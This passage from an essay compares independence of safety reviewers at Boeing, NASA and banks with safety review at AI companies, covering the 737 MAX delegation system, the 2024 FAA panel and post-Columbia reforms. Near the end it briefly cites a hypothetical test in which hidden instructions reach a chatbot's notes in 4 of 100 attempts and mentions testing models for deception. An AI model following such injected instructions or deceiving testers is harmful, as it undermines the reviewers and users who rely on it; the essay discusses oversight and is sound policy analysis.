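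According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about problems but failed to give the agency information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't report them to the FAA, and the company didn't change the design enough.

Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing wasn't required to share the result, and the committee called for a rule requiring disclosure. Working close to the engineers evidently helped these employees learn about dangers, but it didn't ensure that people outside the company would hear about them.

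The committee's report also cites a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, about four months before the FAA certified the aircraft. Of the employees with delegated authority who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey did not measure how many approvals the pressure changed, and it left out engineers in a separate organisation, who might also have felt pressure. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020.

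An outside regulator didn't solve the problem. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on Results of 2019 FAA Employee Survey* (2020), the committee's leaders complained that FAA staff had described a pattern of senior officials giving way. The FAA's experts didn't depend on Boeing for their pay, but their managers could still overrule them, much as the head of Google's Responsible Innovation team reportedly overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready.

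### Independence on paper after 2020

Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA approves each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a fine. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of these employees from its design engineers and business units. The next year it appointed an ombudsperson to advise those who had problems.

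The law also required an outside review, and the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* appeared in February 2024. Its panel of experts conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel found that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still punish an employee through her salary or by ranking her higher for temporary layoffs. Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

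Some engineers' reporting lines had changed only on the organisation chart. They had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.

Reporting systems had a similar weakness. In 2019 Boeing set up a confidential channel called Speak Up, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Those managers sometimes had to investigate reports from their own chain of command. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus award in 2022.

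The panel also found that independence caused problems. Some employees hesitated to talk to colleagues who held delegated powers about whether a design met the rules, because a heated discussion might look like interference. This is good evidence for the worry that engineers become guarded with a reviewer who can stop their launch. A separate problem was that FAA staff asked some of the employees with delegated powers for information outside their official duties, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers.

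The closest parallel to the breakup of an AI safety unit is what happened to Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how pilots use an aircraft's controls. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, these specialists worked closely together in the Seattle area, and the FAA panel described their work as the industry's gold standard. Their influence then eroded as Boeing reorganised, decentralised, cut staff and moved its headquarters. Decentralisation may not have been the main cause, since the other changes happened over the same years. But by 2024 senior leaders wanted to restore human factors as a separate technical discipline, evidently because they had decided that scattered expertise wasn't enough.

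The panel relied mostly on interviews, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. It couldn't say how much the 2021 reorganisation had achieved, partly because Boeing didn't supply figures on its effects when asked. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a senator said interference was still occurring and noted that the FAA had given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan instead of the six months the panel proposed. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

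### Safety staff paid by the shuttle programme

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't get any. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle managers had been overconfident and bureaucratic. They were also rushing to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. Warwick reported that NASA had put cost and schedule ahead of safety after cutting the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

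NASA had separate safety offices, but they depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, so the managers whose work they examined could decide how much of that examination to fund. The safety staff who attended the meetings about the foam said little. Investigators of the Challenger accident had criticised a "silent safety" system in 1986, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a very different one 17 years later. According to ISHN's *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture*, NASA promised to change after Challenger and did for a time, but then drifted back.

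The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA's headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's costs or schedule. Under the proposal, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal. That power mattered a great deal because managers had come to regard foam strikes as routine after earlier shuttles survived them. AI companies also face the temptation to treat warnings as routine. For example, Anthropic's staff sometimes dismissed warnings about its training environments as false alarms.

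NASA made its risk control more independent in stages. By March 2004, according to NASA, it had formed an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and reviews for the whole agency. It then gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who shared it among senior specialists. Within a few years, it had engineers and safety officers working alongside each project but answering to a separate organisation that the project doesn't fund. They can take disputes as far as NASA's administrator. This arrangement closely resembles embedding safety reviewers in a product team without giving the product manager control of their careers.

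The technical problem was harder to fix. An independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again, according to BTW Media. The shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005 anyway, and its tank shed another large piece of foam. NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended waiting because they still thought the foam was dangerous. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely, though one safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Unlike the engineers who had worried about Columbia, the two officials got their objection to the administrator, and everybody knew he had rejected it.

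The shuttle's later safety record can't show whether these changes worked. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights up to Columbia and none in the next 22. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 67% ((111/113)²² ≈ 0.67).

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

| Field | What reviewers check against | Who outside can stop the work | How outsiders see failure |
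|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Capital rules and trading limits | Bank supervisors | Share prices and bad loans |
| Airliners | Certification rules | The aviation regulator | Crashes and reported defects |
| Space shuttle | NASA's own technical standards | No safety regulator | Lost or damaged shuttles |
| Frontier AI models | Mostly the company's own tests and thresholds | No regulator in the United States approves models before release | Incidents that companies or victims disclose |

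The FAA panel could compare Boeing with detailed federal rules and an international manual on safety management. An AI reviewer often has no agreed standard, so she has to defend the one she used as well as her finding. If hidden instructions get into a chatbot's notes in 4 out of 100 attempts, the product manager can reply that nobody has established that 4 is too many. The reviewer therefore needs more protection from that manager than a Boeing engineer does.

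Separating safety staff from developers also does more harm when there are no agreed tests. JPL's experts could meet twice a year because they already knew how metal behaves in heat and cold. Someone who tests a new AI model for deception may have to invent the test, and will probably need help from the researchers who trained the model. Moving her to global affairs or the legal department might give her independence but leave her with little to measure.

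Losses are easier to study when they are common. An AI company could count cases of fraud or fake intimate images before and after a reorganisation, but a catastrophe that happens once in a hundred releases would be as hard to learn from as the shuttle's record. Even with perfect data, a comparison like Ellul and Yerramilli's would be difficult, because they studied 72 banks and far fewer companies build frontier models.

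The bank study has a further advantage over the other two cases because it includes banks that came through the crisis well. Investigators examined Boeing and NASA because people had died, and they found reviewers who depended on the organisation they were checking. They might have found the same weakness at a manufacturer whose aircraft never crashed, but no panel investigated one.
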